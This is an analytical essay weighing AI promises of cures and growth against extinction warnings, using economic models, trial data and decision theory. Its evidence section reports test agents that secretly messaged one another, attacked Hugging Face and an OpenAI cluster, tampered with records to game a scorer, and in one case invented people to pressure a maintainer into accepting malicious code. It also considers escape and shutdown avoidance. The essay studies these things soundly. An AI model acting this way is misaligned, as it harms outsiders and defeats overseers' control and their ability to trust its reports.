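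A model that solves one problem in eleven is very useful to someone who has a long list and doesn't mind which problems get solved, but patients with a particular disease need a cure for that disease. The manuscripts are good evidence that AI can produce new and correct mathematics, but much weaker evidence that it can solve a problem somebody else has chosen.

The Navier–Stokes proof also shows that a correct answer may not be immediately useful. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and check it in Lean. Two weeks after OpenAI announced it, mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was right but had learned very little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could advance the field after "some serious re-writing". Tristan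 Buckmaster, who had also been working on the problem, said a deeper understanding of the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft. For the proof to lead to those models, somebody must first extract a method from it.

On 26 October OpenAI made a further claim, announcing a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. For now, outsiders have no more reason to believe this claim than any other unpublished proof from the company.

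### From a discovery to a cure

*AI is changing math* (Axios, 2026) suggests that AI's growing mathematical ability could speed up discoveries in medicine. It might, but a cure, unlike a proof, has to be tested in people.

Drug researchers usually begin with a target, such as a protein that seems to drive a disease, and look for a molecule that changes how the target behaves. AI already helps with this step. Hassabis won his Nobel Prize for work on predicting a protein's shape, which can help a chemist design a molecule to fit it. Researchers can't tell from the shape whether blocking the protein would help a patient. They test the molecule for toxicity in cells and animals, and then test it in people. Phase 1 trials check safety and dosage in a small group, phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or the existing treatment in a much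 larger group. If regulators approve the drug, a company still has to manufacture it, and somebody has to pay for it.

Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, often because they don't work well enough. The value of AI in medicine therefore depends heavily on whether it lowers that failure rate. Suppose hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and ten succeed. If AI designs a thousand candidates that are no better than the old ones, hospitals can still test only 100, and ten will succeed. Twenty would succeed if the 100 they tested were twice as likely to work. We can't tell from an announcement that AI has designed promising molecules whether those molecules are more likely to succeed in trials.

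Amodei's forecast relies on drugs becoming very effective, because he expects such drugs to need smaller and quicker trials. This is reasonable for a drug that clears an infection within days. It is less convincing for a drug meant to prevent dementia, because researchers have to wait to see who develops dementia, however well the drug works. They could measure something that changes sooner, such as a protein in the blood, but they would first have to show that it predicts dementia.

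Any of these steps can delay a cure. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but manufacturers did not produce penicillin in large quantities until the 1940s. AI might have identified and purified the active substance much faster, but people would still have had to build the factories.

### Growth

Forecasts of economic growth extend gains like those in software to the whole economy. A common first approximation is to multiply the share of the economy's costs that AI affects by the average saving on them. If AI affects 5% of costs and reduces them by 15%, the economy gains 0.75%. If it affects half of all costs and reduces them by half, the economy gains 25%. These figures are invented, but they show how two economists who agree about what AI can do today may produce forecasts that differ more than thirtyfold because they disagree about how many tasks AI will take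 over and how much it will save on each.

Multiplication works badly for large changes, because tasks depend on one another. Demirer and colleagues cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Charles Jones among those who suggest that big savings on some tasks need not raise total output in proportion. When developers write code faster than colleagues can review it, the unreviewed code piles up. What matters is how easily AI's work can replace the human work that follows it, which economists measure with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. A simple version of the calculation, with equal weight on AI's work A and human work H, is:

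Output = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Both A and H start at 1. Demirer and colleagues estimate from their software data that σ is 0.25, so ρ is −3. If AI's work doubles and human work stays the same, output rises to (½ × ⅛ + ½)^(−1/3), or about 1.21. The table shows the increase in output for this and other cases.

| How easily AI's work replaces human work | AI's work doubles | AI's work grows tenfold | AI's work grows without limit |
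|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.25) | 21% | 26% | 26% |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 41% | 216% | no limit |
| Perfectly | 50% | 450% | no limit |

With the estimate for software, even an infinite amount of AI work raises output by only 26%. Spread over ten years, that is about 2.3% a year, after which this source of growth runs out. Anyone who forecasts abundance has to assume that AI's work can replace human work much more easily than this estimate implies, or that no essential task will need a human. Someone who expects modest growth assumes that some essential tasks still will.

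Present data can't settle which assumption will hold in 2035. The estimate of 0.25 covers only software and the tools of the past few years, and Demirer and colleagues say the constraint may loosen as AI produces code that needs less review. There is some sign of this already, since autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, while the full set of tools raised them by 30%. The company that He and colleagues studied handed much of its reviewing to AI, which removes the bottleneck if the AI reviews well enough.

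So far, AI's effect on whole economies is hard to see. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which describes more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers, estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. Derek Thompson noted that American growth was about average. These findings don't support claims that abundance has begun, but they are weak evidence against the promise, since new technologies often take years to show up in national statistics. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that computers were not visible in productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did pick up in the second half of the 1990s.

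### Promises that have fallen due

In June 2025 Altman wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that can work out novel insights, though he did not say how profound the insights would be. By October 2026 this had come true, at least in mathematics. Scientific American reported that one result, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, was less novel than it had first seemed. Its key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. But human mathematicians also build on earlier papers, and Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

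In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, called the announcement "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. OpenAI's staff admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts. Even so, AI produced original mathematics within a year.

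Outsiders have underestimated AI too. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao thought that problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, were too hard for AI to solve in real time. Prediction markets put the chance of AI winning gold by the end of the year at less than 20%, though their criteria were slightly stricter than those AI went on to meet. The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model not built specially for the contest reached the gold-medal standard that summer.

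Forecasts about what AI would do inside companies have a mixed record. The software company that set out to double its pull requests succeeded in ten months, two months early, but nobody knows how much the additional code is worth. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, about half that share reported a reduction.

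These few cases weren't chosen at random, so they can't establish how often such promises come true. They are consistent with the software data, though, because people predicted what AI would be able to do better than they predicted its effects. The promises of cures and abundance are predictions about effects.

### What would make the promises less speculative

Amodei expects powerful AI to raise the number of major discoveries in biology from about one a year to at least ten. If biologists who don't work for an AI company counted ten discoveries on the scale of CRISPR in each of two consecutive years, the central step of his forecast would no longer be speculative. To support his promise to patients, AI-designed drugs would still need to pass phase 3 trials much more often than other drugs, in studies run by people with no financial stake in the results. Eventually, death rates would have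 to fall. He predicts that cancer deaths will drop by at least 95%, and health services could detect a decline of 20% or 30% long before that.

Abundance would appear first at the stages where people now slow production. Software releases and use would have to grow about as fast as the amount of code, and the same would have to happen in industries that make physical goods. National productivity would then have to grow much faster than usual for several years. Since a few owners could take most of the gains, typical incomes would also have to rise, or the prices of necessities such as housing, energy and medical care would have to fall.

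Some of the promises will remain speculative for a long time whatever AI achieves. For example, the oldest person alive is under 120, so nobody can turn 150 for at least another thirty years. Until then, the best evidence that people could live that long would come from treatments that greatly extend the lives of animals and reduce deaths among very old people.

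## The evidence for the extinction warnings

The evidence for the warnings concerns individual steps in the argument behind them, and some of it is now quite direct. In July 2026, OpenAI and a British government institute each discovered that AI agents they were testing had attacked outsiders, and both published accounts.

### Agents that attacked outsiders

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a difficult hacking test in which an agent proves it has broken into a program by retrieving a secret code. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them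 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A few days later, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until a week after it happened. Some of its staff had noticed the agents' messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what the messages meant.

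All this is strong evidence that a leading company can lose control of its agents for days without knowing it. It is weaker evidence that people would fail to regain control, because OpenAI did regain it. OpenAI had also left off many of the safeguards it applies to its public products. It later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test, and estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These are OpenAI's own figures, and METR did not assess the safeguards. Even with a hundredfold improvement, a company that runs a million protected agents could expect more failures than one that runs a thousand unprotected ones.

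The agents' aim was small. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scoring program worked. The agents already knew how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but believed the program would reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check for this, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

This fits Carlsmith's point that power is useful for almost any goal. Agents that wanted only to pass a test collected passwords and administrator rights, and some did so to benefit the group after they had stopped working on their own tasks. But their behavior doesn't show that AI systems will develop aims incompatible with human survival. Some agents refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing. Others agreed to end their own runs to get information for the rest, which you wouldn't expect from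 systems that put their own survival first. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

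Nine of the 43 runs is about one in five, but this isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off the filters against misuse and not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs it had set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going outside the exercise. AISI doesn't know when the agents realised they were dealing with real people, or to what extent they thought the test was fictional.

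OpenAI's agents tampered with records of their own actions to fool the scoring program. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". But the agent in AISI's worst case set out to deceive a human, although nobody had told it to.

Both incidents weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that an AI system would have to behave well in minor jobs before anyone gave it an important one. The tests themselves exposed outsiders to harm, and OpenAI's agents spent days trying to make cheating look like success. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a careful reviewer and a routine security alert were enough to stop agents from two of the most advanced AI companies. AISI thought the margin was narrow in several cases.

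### Help with making a virus

An AI system that stays under control could still help its user kill a great many people, perhaps by engineering a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this fear in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The models had no filters to block dangerous requests.

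| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row is the main measure Hong and colleagues chose in advance, and it shows no benefit from AI. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance. When they later pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI slightly reducing the chance of success or doubling it. Only nine people completed the central tasks, too few for the trial to detect a moderate effect.

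AI was most useful for step-by-step instructions, but it often gave people the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. But Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, so their results don't show how much the models of late 2026 would help. They also don't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who is more likely to make a weapon than an undergraduate with no laboratory experience. Even a novice who succeeded would have been far from making a weapon, and a weapon that killed millions would leave most of humanity alive.

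In the trial, models that did well on written biology tests gave novices little measurable help with laboratory work, which should also lower our expectations of how quickly AI will produce cures. But a new drug has to pass clinical trials, a delay that someone trying to spread a disease wouldn't face.

### What sceptics could say in 2025

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis listed three things that extinction warnings require: sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that nobody can correct. He wrote that nobody had observed any of them.

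His claim about strategic awareness no longer looks right. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reasoned about how OpenAI would score them, divided up the work and pursued a plan for days, although they were wrong about the scoring and he didn't say how much awareness would count. His claim about misalignment has held up better. The agents pursued goals that nobody intended, but they killed no one, and OpenAI's hundredfold improvement suggests that people can at least reduce the problem.

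El Louadi also argued that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make us more sceptical of one. But for nearly all of that time, no AI system could do useful research on AI, so even people who believed in a future explosion would not have expected one yet. Its absence therefore hardly favours either side. One of his graphs shows that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains have to shrink as models approach full marks.

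He sorted the risks of AI into "observable" ones, such as job losses, and "speculative" ones, such as misaligned superintelligence. But his evidence of job losses is a forecast that more than 300 million jobs are "at risk". If he counts a forecast about jobs as an observation, he needs a further reason to call forecasts about losing control of AI speculative.

### An intelligence explosion

Self-improvement is the requirement with the most new evidence from 2026, though El Louadi is still correct that nobody has seen it run on its own. In September, 22 researchers published a paper on what would happen if AI took over the work of improving AI. They included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the methods behind today's systems. They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed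 into months or less.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* mainly argues that companies can copy an AI that does research. A few thousand people now do the most advanced research on AI. If AI could do their work, companies could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, which would then build better ones. In August Anthropic reported that AI was completing 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. This is Anthropic's own measurement of how much of the work AI does, and it doesn't show whether progress has accelerated as a result.

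Whether AI progress accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI's ability takes twelve months to double, and each doubling doubles how fast AI can do research. The next doubling takes nine months if it needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, or 18 months if it needs three times as much. The table shows both cases, using these invented numbers.

| Doubling | Each needs 1.5 times as much research | Each needs 3 times as much research |
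|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 18 months |
| Third | 6.8 months | 27 months |
| Fourth | 5.1 months | 40.5 months |

In the first case, the doubling times shrink so fast that their total never exceeds 48 months, so AI's ability would grow without limit within four years. The philosopher Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time needed to go once around the loop would have to fall rapidly towards zero. If engineers always needed three months to train and test a model twice as good as the last, ability could double only four times a year. It would still grow sixteenfold every year, so Ord's result is a better objection to infinite growth than to growth too fast for governments to follow.

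Economists disagree with the simplest version of the objection that research gets harder. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models two effects that can offset this difficulty: advances in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. The 22 researchers think there is preliminary evidence that the loop could overcome such obstacles. They also concede that a shortage of computer hardware, tasks that are hard to automate or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

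Experts were already drawing opposite conclusions from the same facts before the recent figures came out. At a workshop in July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that some saw AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as a mundane extension of the software researchers have long used.

Pachocki and Clark work for companies that gain if investors think AI is about to become enormously powerful. But they signed in a personal capacity, and the paper proposes placing government-supervised auditors inside those companies and limiting how fast AI's capabilities grow.

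Both the promise and the warning require superhuman AI, which an intelligence explosion would make more likely. The 22 researchers expect an explosion to bring forward AI's benefits as well as its dangers. It would probably strengthen the case for the warning more, because people would have months instead of years to notice that they were losing control, while patients would still have to wait for drug trials. 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, reported the researchers' statement that losing control could, in the most extreme case, lead to human extinction. The statement includes no estimate of how likely that is.

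### Putting a number on extinction

Other researchers gave estimates in a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited, had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Randomly chosen groups of them each received one of three versions of a question about extinction. Each version also covered outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of its power.

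| Chance of extinction or a similarly severe, permanent loss of power | Median answer |
|---|---|
| From future advances in AI | 5% |
| From future advances in AI, within 100 years | 5% |
| From people's inability to control future advanced AI | 10% |

A catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than all kinds together. Yet respondents asked about the narrower danger gave a median estimate twice as high as those asked about the broader one. Each person answered only one version, so no individual was inconsistent, but a few extra words in the question seem to have changed the answers considerably.

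Forecasters disagree even more. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, put it at 0.38%. The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is far above either median, although it covers a much shorter period.

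People often quote two other figures in arguments about extinction. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gave at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reports in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* that 53% of respondents to the 2023 survey thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely. Neither figure is an estimate of the chance of extinction, and someone could accept both and still expect people to stay in control.

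Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on such probabilities. Like Gold, they object that there are no past cases to count. They add that, unlike in poker, there is no exact model to calculate from. That leaves personal judgement, and people's estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more, as they did in the tournament.

One reply is that judgement can be good even without a count or a model, as superforecasters have shown by predicting elections and wars better than most people do. But their record is little evidence of how well they can judge the chances of very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none of them happens, we have good reason to prefer the second forecaster, because there would be only about a 5% chance of avoiding all 300 if each had a 1% chance of happening.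 If they had forecast only a single disaster, such as human extinction, and it didn't happen, we would have almost no reason to prefer one forecaster over the other.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore convincing against treating 5% or 10% as a measurement. It is equally convincing against treating the risk as zero or one in a million, since those figures have no better support. We can reasonably conclude from the estimates that many informed people think the danger deserves serious attention but have no agreed way of working out its size.

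The same objection applies to the chance that AI will end nearly all disease by 2036, since nobody has a record of such events either. But this promise is easier to score in parts. If Amodei listed fifty diseases and gave a date for each cure, we could estimate his accuracy from the early results, well before the last date. Someone who predicts extinction can be scored only on the steps that come before it.

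### Warnings that have fallen due

In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate committee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Hong and colleagues ran their trial two years later and found no significant benefit to novices, so two years looks too early. The trial doesn't settle whether three years was also too early, because the models of July 2026 were a year newer. The absence of such an attack wouldn't settle it either, because he was speaking about what people would be able to do.

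An older warning was less accurate. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released the model that November and said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was not the danger OpenAI had feared, though later models did make deceptive text easy to produce.

Warnings about how AI would misbehave have been more accurate than these warnings about when people would misuse it. In its account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes an AI system from a decade earlier that was supposed to win a boat race but instead kept circling to hit the same targets, because they earned points. Safety researchers used such cases to argue that more capable systems would find more damaging ways to cheat. The agents of July 2026 proved them right, though few of these researchers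 had given a date.

### Observations that would change the estimate

How much an event should change your estimate of a danger depends on how likely the event would have been if the danger were small. Suppose you put the chance of extinction at 5%. If you think an incident like the one at Hugging Face was twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't, your estimate should rise to about 9.5%. If you had expected agents to break out of their tests sooner or later in either world, your estimate should stay at 5%.

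An escape with every safeguard switched on would be more worrying than the July incidents, especially if the agents then hid from people for weeks or copied themselves to other computers to avoid a shutdown. It would be worse still if this served no task they had been given, because that would be evidence about their aims, and the incidents of 2026 provide little such evidence. If the biology trial were repeated with current models and many novices succeeded, the estimate for deliberate attacks would rise. If AI progress sped up at a company whose staff and computing power had stayed the same, that would be a sign that an intelligence explosion had begun, and would make both cures and catastrophe more likely.

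The estimate should fall if outside testers find, over several years, that agents with full safeguards misbehave less often as they become more capable. The rate would have to fall faster than the number of agents grows, or the number of incidents would still rise. A reliable way to read a model's aims from its internal workings would help too, since testers could then check whether good behaviour was only an attempt to pass the test. If companies automated nearly all their AI research and progress did not speed up, that would be strong evidence against an explosion, and against Amodei's timetable if biology worked the same way. A few quiet years with agents like today's would be much weaker evidence, because even Coxon and Hubinger think the present danger of extinction is low or absent.

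## How to decide when great benefit and extinction are both only possible

Governments can't wait for most of this evidence before deciding how fast AI should develop. They are already permitting large training runs, approving data centres and writing safety rules, and some of these decisions depend on outcomes whose probability nobody can reliably estimate. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson found the same problem in debates about nanotechnology. Enthusiasts expected tiny devices that would clear arteries and destroy cancer cells, while critics feared self-replicating machines that might replace the human race. Nobody knew whether engineers could build any of these, so Hansson looked for a way to test the arguments without estimating probabilities.

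### Arguments that rest on "can"

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) calls this kind of argument a mere possibility argument. It has a negative and a positive version, in which A is something people might do and B is a possible result.

| Negative version | Positive version |
|---|---|
| A can lead to B. | A can lead to B. |
| B should not happen. | B should happen. |
| So people should not do A. | So people should do A. |

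"AI can kill everyone, so we should stop it" is a negative argument, and "AI can cure cancer, so we should speed it up" is a positive one. Both conclude what we should do from what AI can do, without any claim about how likely the outcome is.

Such an argument can still be sound. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is loaded, but the visitor should obviously listen. He loses nothing by putting the pistol down, and pulling the trigger couldn't do him any comparable good.

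Most decisions about technology are harder. Hansson's contrasting case is a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a particular organ, because they might prove toxic after years of use. That is possible, but they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments.

He also points out that people can produce these arguments without limit. Almost any action or failure to act could start a social conflict that ends in a war, so this possibility is no reason to prefer one option to another. He recommends ignoring possibilities that apply equally to every option. One way to spot them is to ask whether the same argument would apply to a different technology. For example, the complaint that nanotechnology could widen the gap between rich and poor applies to nearly any useful invention.

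The supply of possibilities is unlimited, so people can choose the ones that suit them. Hansson observed that those who predicted great benefits from nanotechnology and those who predicted disasters were each aware of the uncertainty in the other group's predictions but played down the uncertainty in their own. He designed two tests to correct for this that each make people look for possibilities that count against their own conclusion.

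### Testing the promise and the warning

In the test of alternative effects, you look for an opposite result that the same action could have. The original argument fails if the opposite result is no less plausible and matters at least as much. Hansson counts two results as equally plausible if nobody can tell which is more plausible.

The argument that we should speed AI up because it can cure cancer fails unless its supporters can show that the cure is more plausible than extinction. Faster development can also lead to extinction, if it leaves engineers less time to find out whether a system is safe. Avoiding extinction matters at least as much as curing cancer, since extinction would kill every cancer patient too. Fortune (2023) made a similar objection to Andreessen's claims about the lives AI could save, citing the lives it could "just as theoretically end".

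The warning does better on this test. If someone argues that we should stop AI because it could kill everyone, the reply has to name a benefit as important as survival, and a cure for cancer is not. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) suggests that a well-behaved superintelligence could help people avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. If one of those dangers could otherwise wipe out humanity, AI might prevent extinction as well as cause it. In that case, someone who relies only on what is possible can't say which is more plausible, so the warning fails too.

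In the test of alternative causes, you ask whether the result is just as possible without the action. Enthusiasts said that nanotechnology could make it possible to desalinate seawater cheaply. Hansson replied that biotechnology might do so instead, and that without a credible outline of the method, the hope was a reason to support research in general but not nanotechnology in particular.

Cancer researchers might likewise find cures through vaccines or specialised programs, without superhuman AI. The bare possibility of a cure is therefore a reason to fund cancer research, but not to hurry towards superintelligence. Amodei's argument is stronger because he explains why very capable general systems would make discoveries faster. But he is then no longer arguing from mere possibility, and his argument supports only the claim that AI would bring the cures sooner.

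The warning still holds even though humanity could die out without AI, perhaps because of an asteroid. AI would add a new danger to the old one, unless it also helped people deflect asteroids. A rival developer is a more serious alternative cause, because if one country stops and another builds the same system, everyone could still die. The warning therefore supports a worldwide halt better than a national one, although a national halt might gain time or make an agreement easier.

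When an argument fails a test, that doesn't prove the opposite conclusion. Hansson notes that if the two possible results are equally important, the original argument loses its force and no opposing argument takes its place. Showing that AI might prevent extinction is therefore not enough to show that we should build it.

### Novelty, reach and irreversibility

In *Coping with the Unpredictable Effects of Future Technologies*, Hansson (2011) later made the two tests part of a longer procedure. People first search for possibilities that point in different directions, and scientists refute some of them or make them more specific. After the tests, people judge how serious the remaining possibilities are, treating novelty, effects without limit in space or time, and interference with complex systems as signs of seriousness. Finally, they look for a course of action they could still defend afterwards,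 however things turned out.

Novelty is a poor reason to treat warnings about AI differently from promises. Novelty matters because it leaves people without experience to guide them, but they have no more experience of superhuman AI producing cures than of it causing disasters.

Extinction would affect every country permanently, but a great benefit such as a cure can also reach everyone and last indefinitely, so scale and duration don't distinguish the two. Vaccination had eradicated smallpox worldwide by 1980, and people born since then have benefited without doing anything.

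People who refuse to build AI now can still build it later, but nobody can reverse an extinction. A similar reason for caution applies in less extreme cases. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed in 2023 that when a technology has both large benefits and large harms, it can be best to adopt it later if the harms are partly irreversible.

Delay isn't fully reversible, though, since patients die in the meantime. Bostrom also warns that a temporary moratorium could become permanent, because people might postpone the launch again each time the date arrived. A good case for delay therefore has to include a way to end the moratorium.

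### How many deaths a delay costs

Andreessen claims that any deceleration of AI will cause deaths. He doesn't say how many, but we can estimate an upper limit. According to Bostrom, 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If AI would eventually prevent all these deaths, and a pause delayed that by a year, the pause would cause about as many deaths as we would expect from an extra 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk.

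Counting only people alive now, a year's pause would therefore be worth it if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, say from 5% to 4%. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.075 points would be enough. Andreessen is right that delay can kill people, but a short delay may still save more lives than it loses.

The calculation changes if future people count as well. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered what humanity loses by delaying space colonisation. He assumed that the surrounding supercluster of galaxies contains about 10 trillion stars, and that each could support a population similar to today's world population. On these assumptions, each second of delay prevents more than 10 trillion people from ever living.

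Bostrom argued that utilitarians who want as many worthwhile lives as possible should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, even though delay means fewer such lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible lives, whereas extinction loses all of them. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he reckoned that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

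As Bostrom accepted in 2003, someone who thinks we owe nothing to people who may never exist will give more weight to developing technology quickly. On this view, a sudden extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut an average of about 40 years from each existing life, a loss he considered comparable in scale to poverty and disease. If new technology might let some people alive today live very long lives, they would also have a strong interest in it arriving before they die.

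Even for people who care about future lives, the 2003 argument doesn't settle what to do about AI. It supports whatever makes humanity's survival more likely. That would be a halt if AI is the greatest danger, but it could be faster development if AI would protect people from something worse.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that a rule of caution can help with such choices. The strong form of the precautionary principle requires regulating any activity that might be harmful, even when nobody can show that harm is likely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that regulation and inaction also create risks, so the principle forbids every option. It would forbid both AI, which might kill people, and a ban on AI, since patients might die without the cures AI could provide.

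He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks. One reason they overlook them is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain. This may explain part of the reaction to AI, since extinction would take away what people already have, while a missed cure is a gain they never receive. But loss aversion concerns losses and gains of the same size, and extinction is a far greater loss than a missed cure, so people who fear it more are not necessarily biased.

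One reply to Sunstein is to limit the precautionary principle to certain kinds of harm. The Rio Declaration of 1992, which he quotes, applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage" and asks for cost-effective measures. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* notes that the strong version of the principle has no such limit. A government could take precautions only against harm from which humanity as a whole could never recover. AI might cause such harm, whereas a ten-year wait for a cure would not, terrible as it would be for the patients. The rule would therefore favour caution about AI, and would not also forbid that caution on the grounds that it delays cures.

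This reply fails if someone argues that humanity needs AI to survive, because both options would then risk irreparable harm and the rule would forbid both. The rule also doesn't specify how much a society should give up to avoid a very small risk. Sunstein himself accepts that a low risk can justify regulation, just as a small chance of fire justifies a smoke alarm. But to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile, people need at least a rough idea of how likely the harm is and how much they would lose by avoiding it.

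### The largest acceptable risk

Suppose people must either build AI now or never build it. Let V0 be the value of going without AI and V1 the value if AI succeeds. Let p be the chance that AI causes extinction, and count extinction as zero. Building AI then has an expected value of (1 − p) × V1, so it is better than going without when:

(1 − p) × V1 > V0, which means p < 1 − V0/V1

If success would make the world 50% better, V1 is 1.5 times V0, and the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. If success would make the world only 10% better, the largest acceptable risk is 9%.

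V1 is an average over everything that might happen if AI doesn't kill everyone, including outcomes where AI disappoints. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI makes the world 50% better, and otherwise it makes no difference. The average improvement is then 10%, and the acceptable risk is 9%, instead of the 33% that would be acceptable if the improvement were certain. The more speculative the promise, the less risk people should run for it. A promoter who wants others to accept a danger needs good evidence for the benefit as well as evidence that the danger is small.

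Two people can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about building AI. Hubinger put the chance of extinction at more than 10%. Someone who took it to be 12% should reject building AI if success would make the world 10% better, but accept it if success would make the world 50% better. Someone who says only that extinction is possible can't use the formula, because it requires a value for p.

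We can't justify more risk just by imagining a more powerful AI. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that the benefits and the danger are correlated, so a more powerful AI would probably raise both p and V1.

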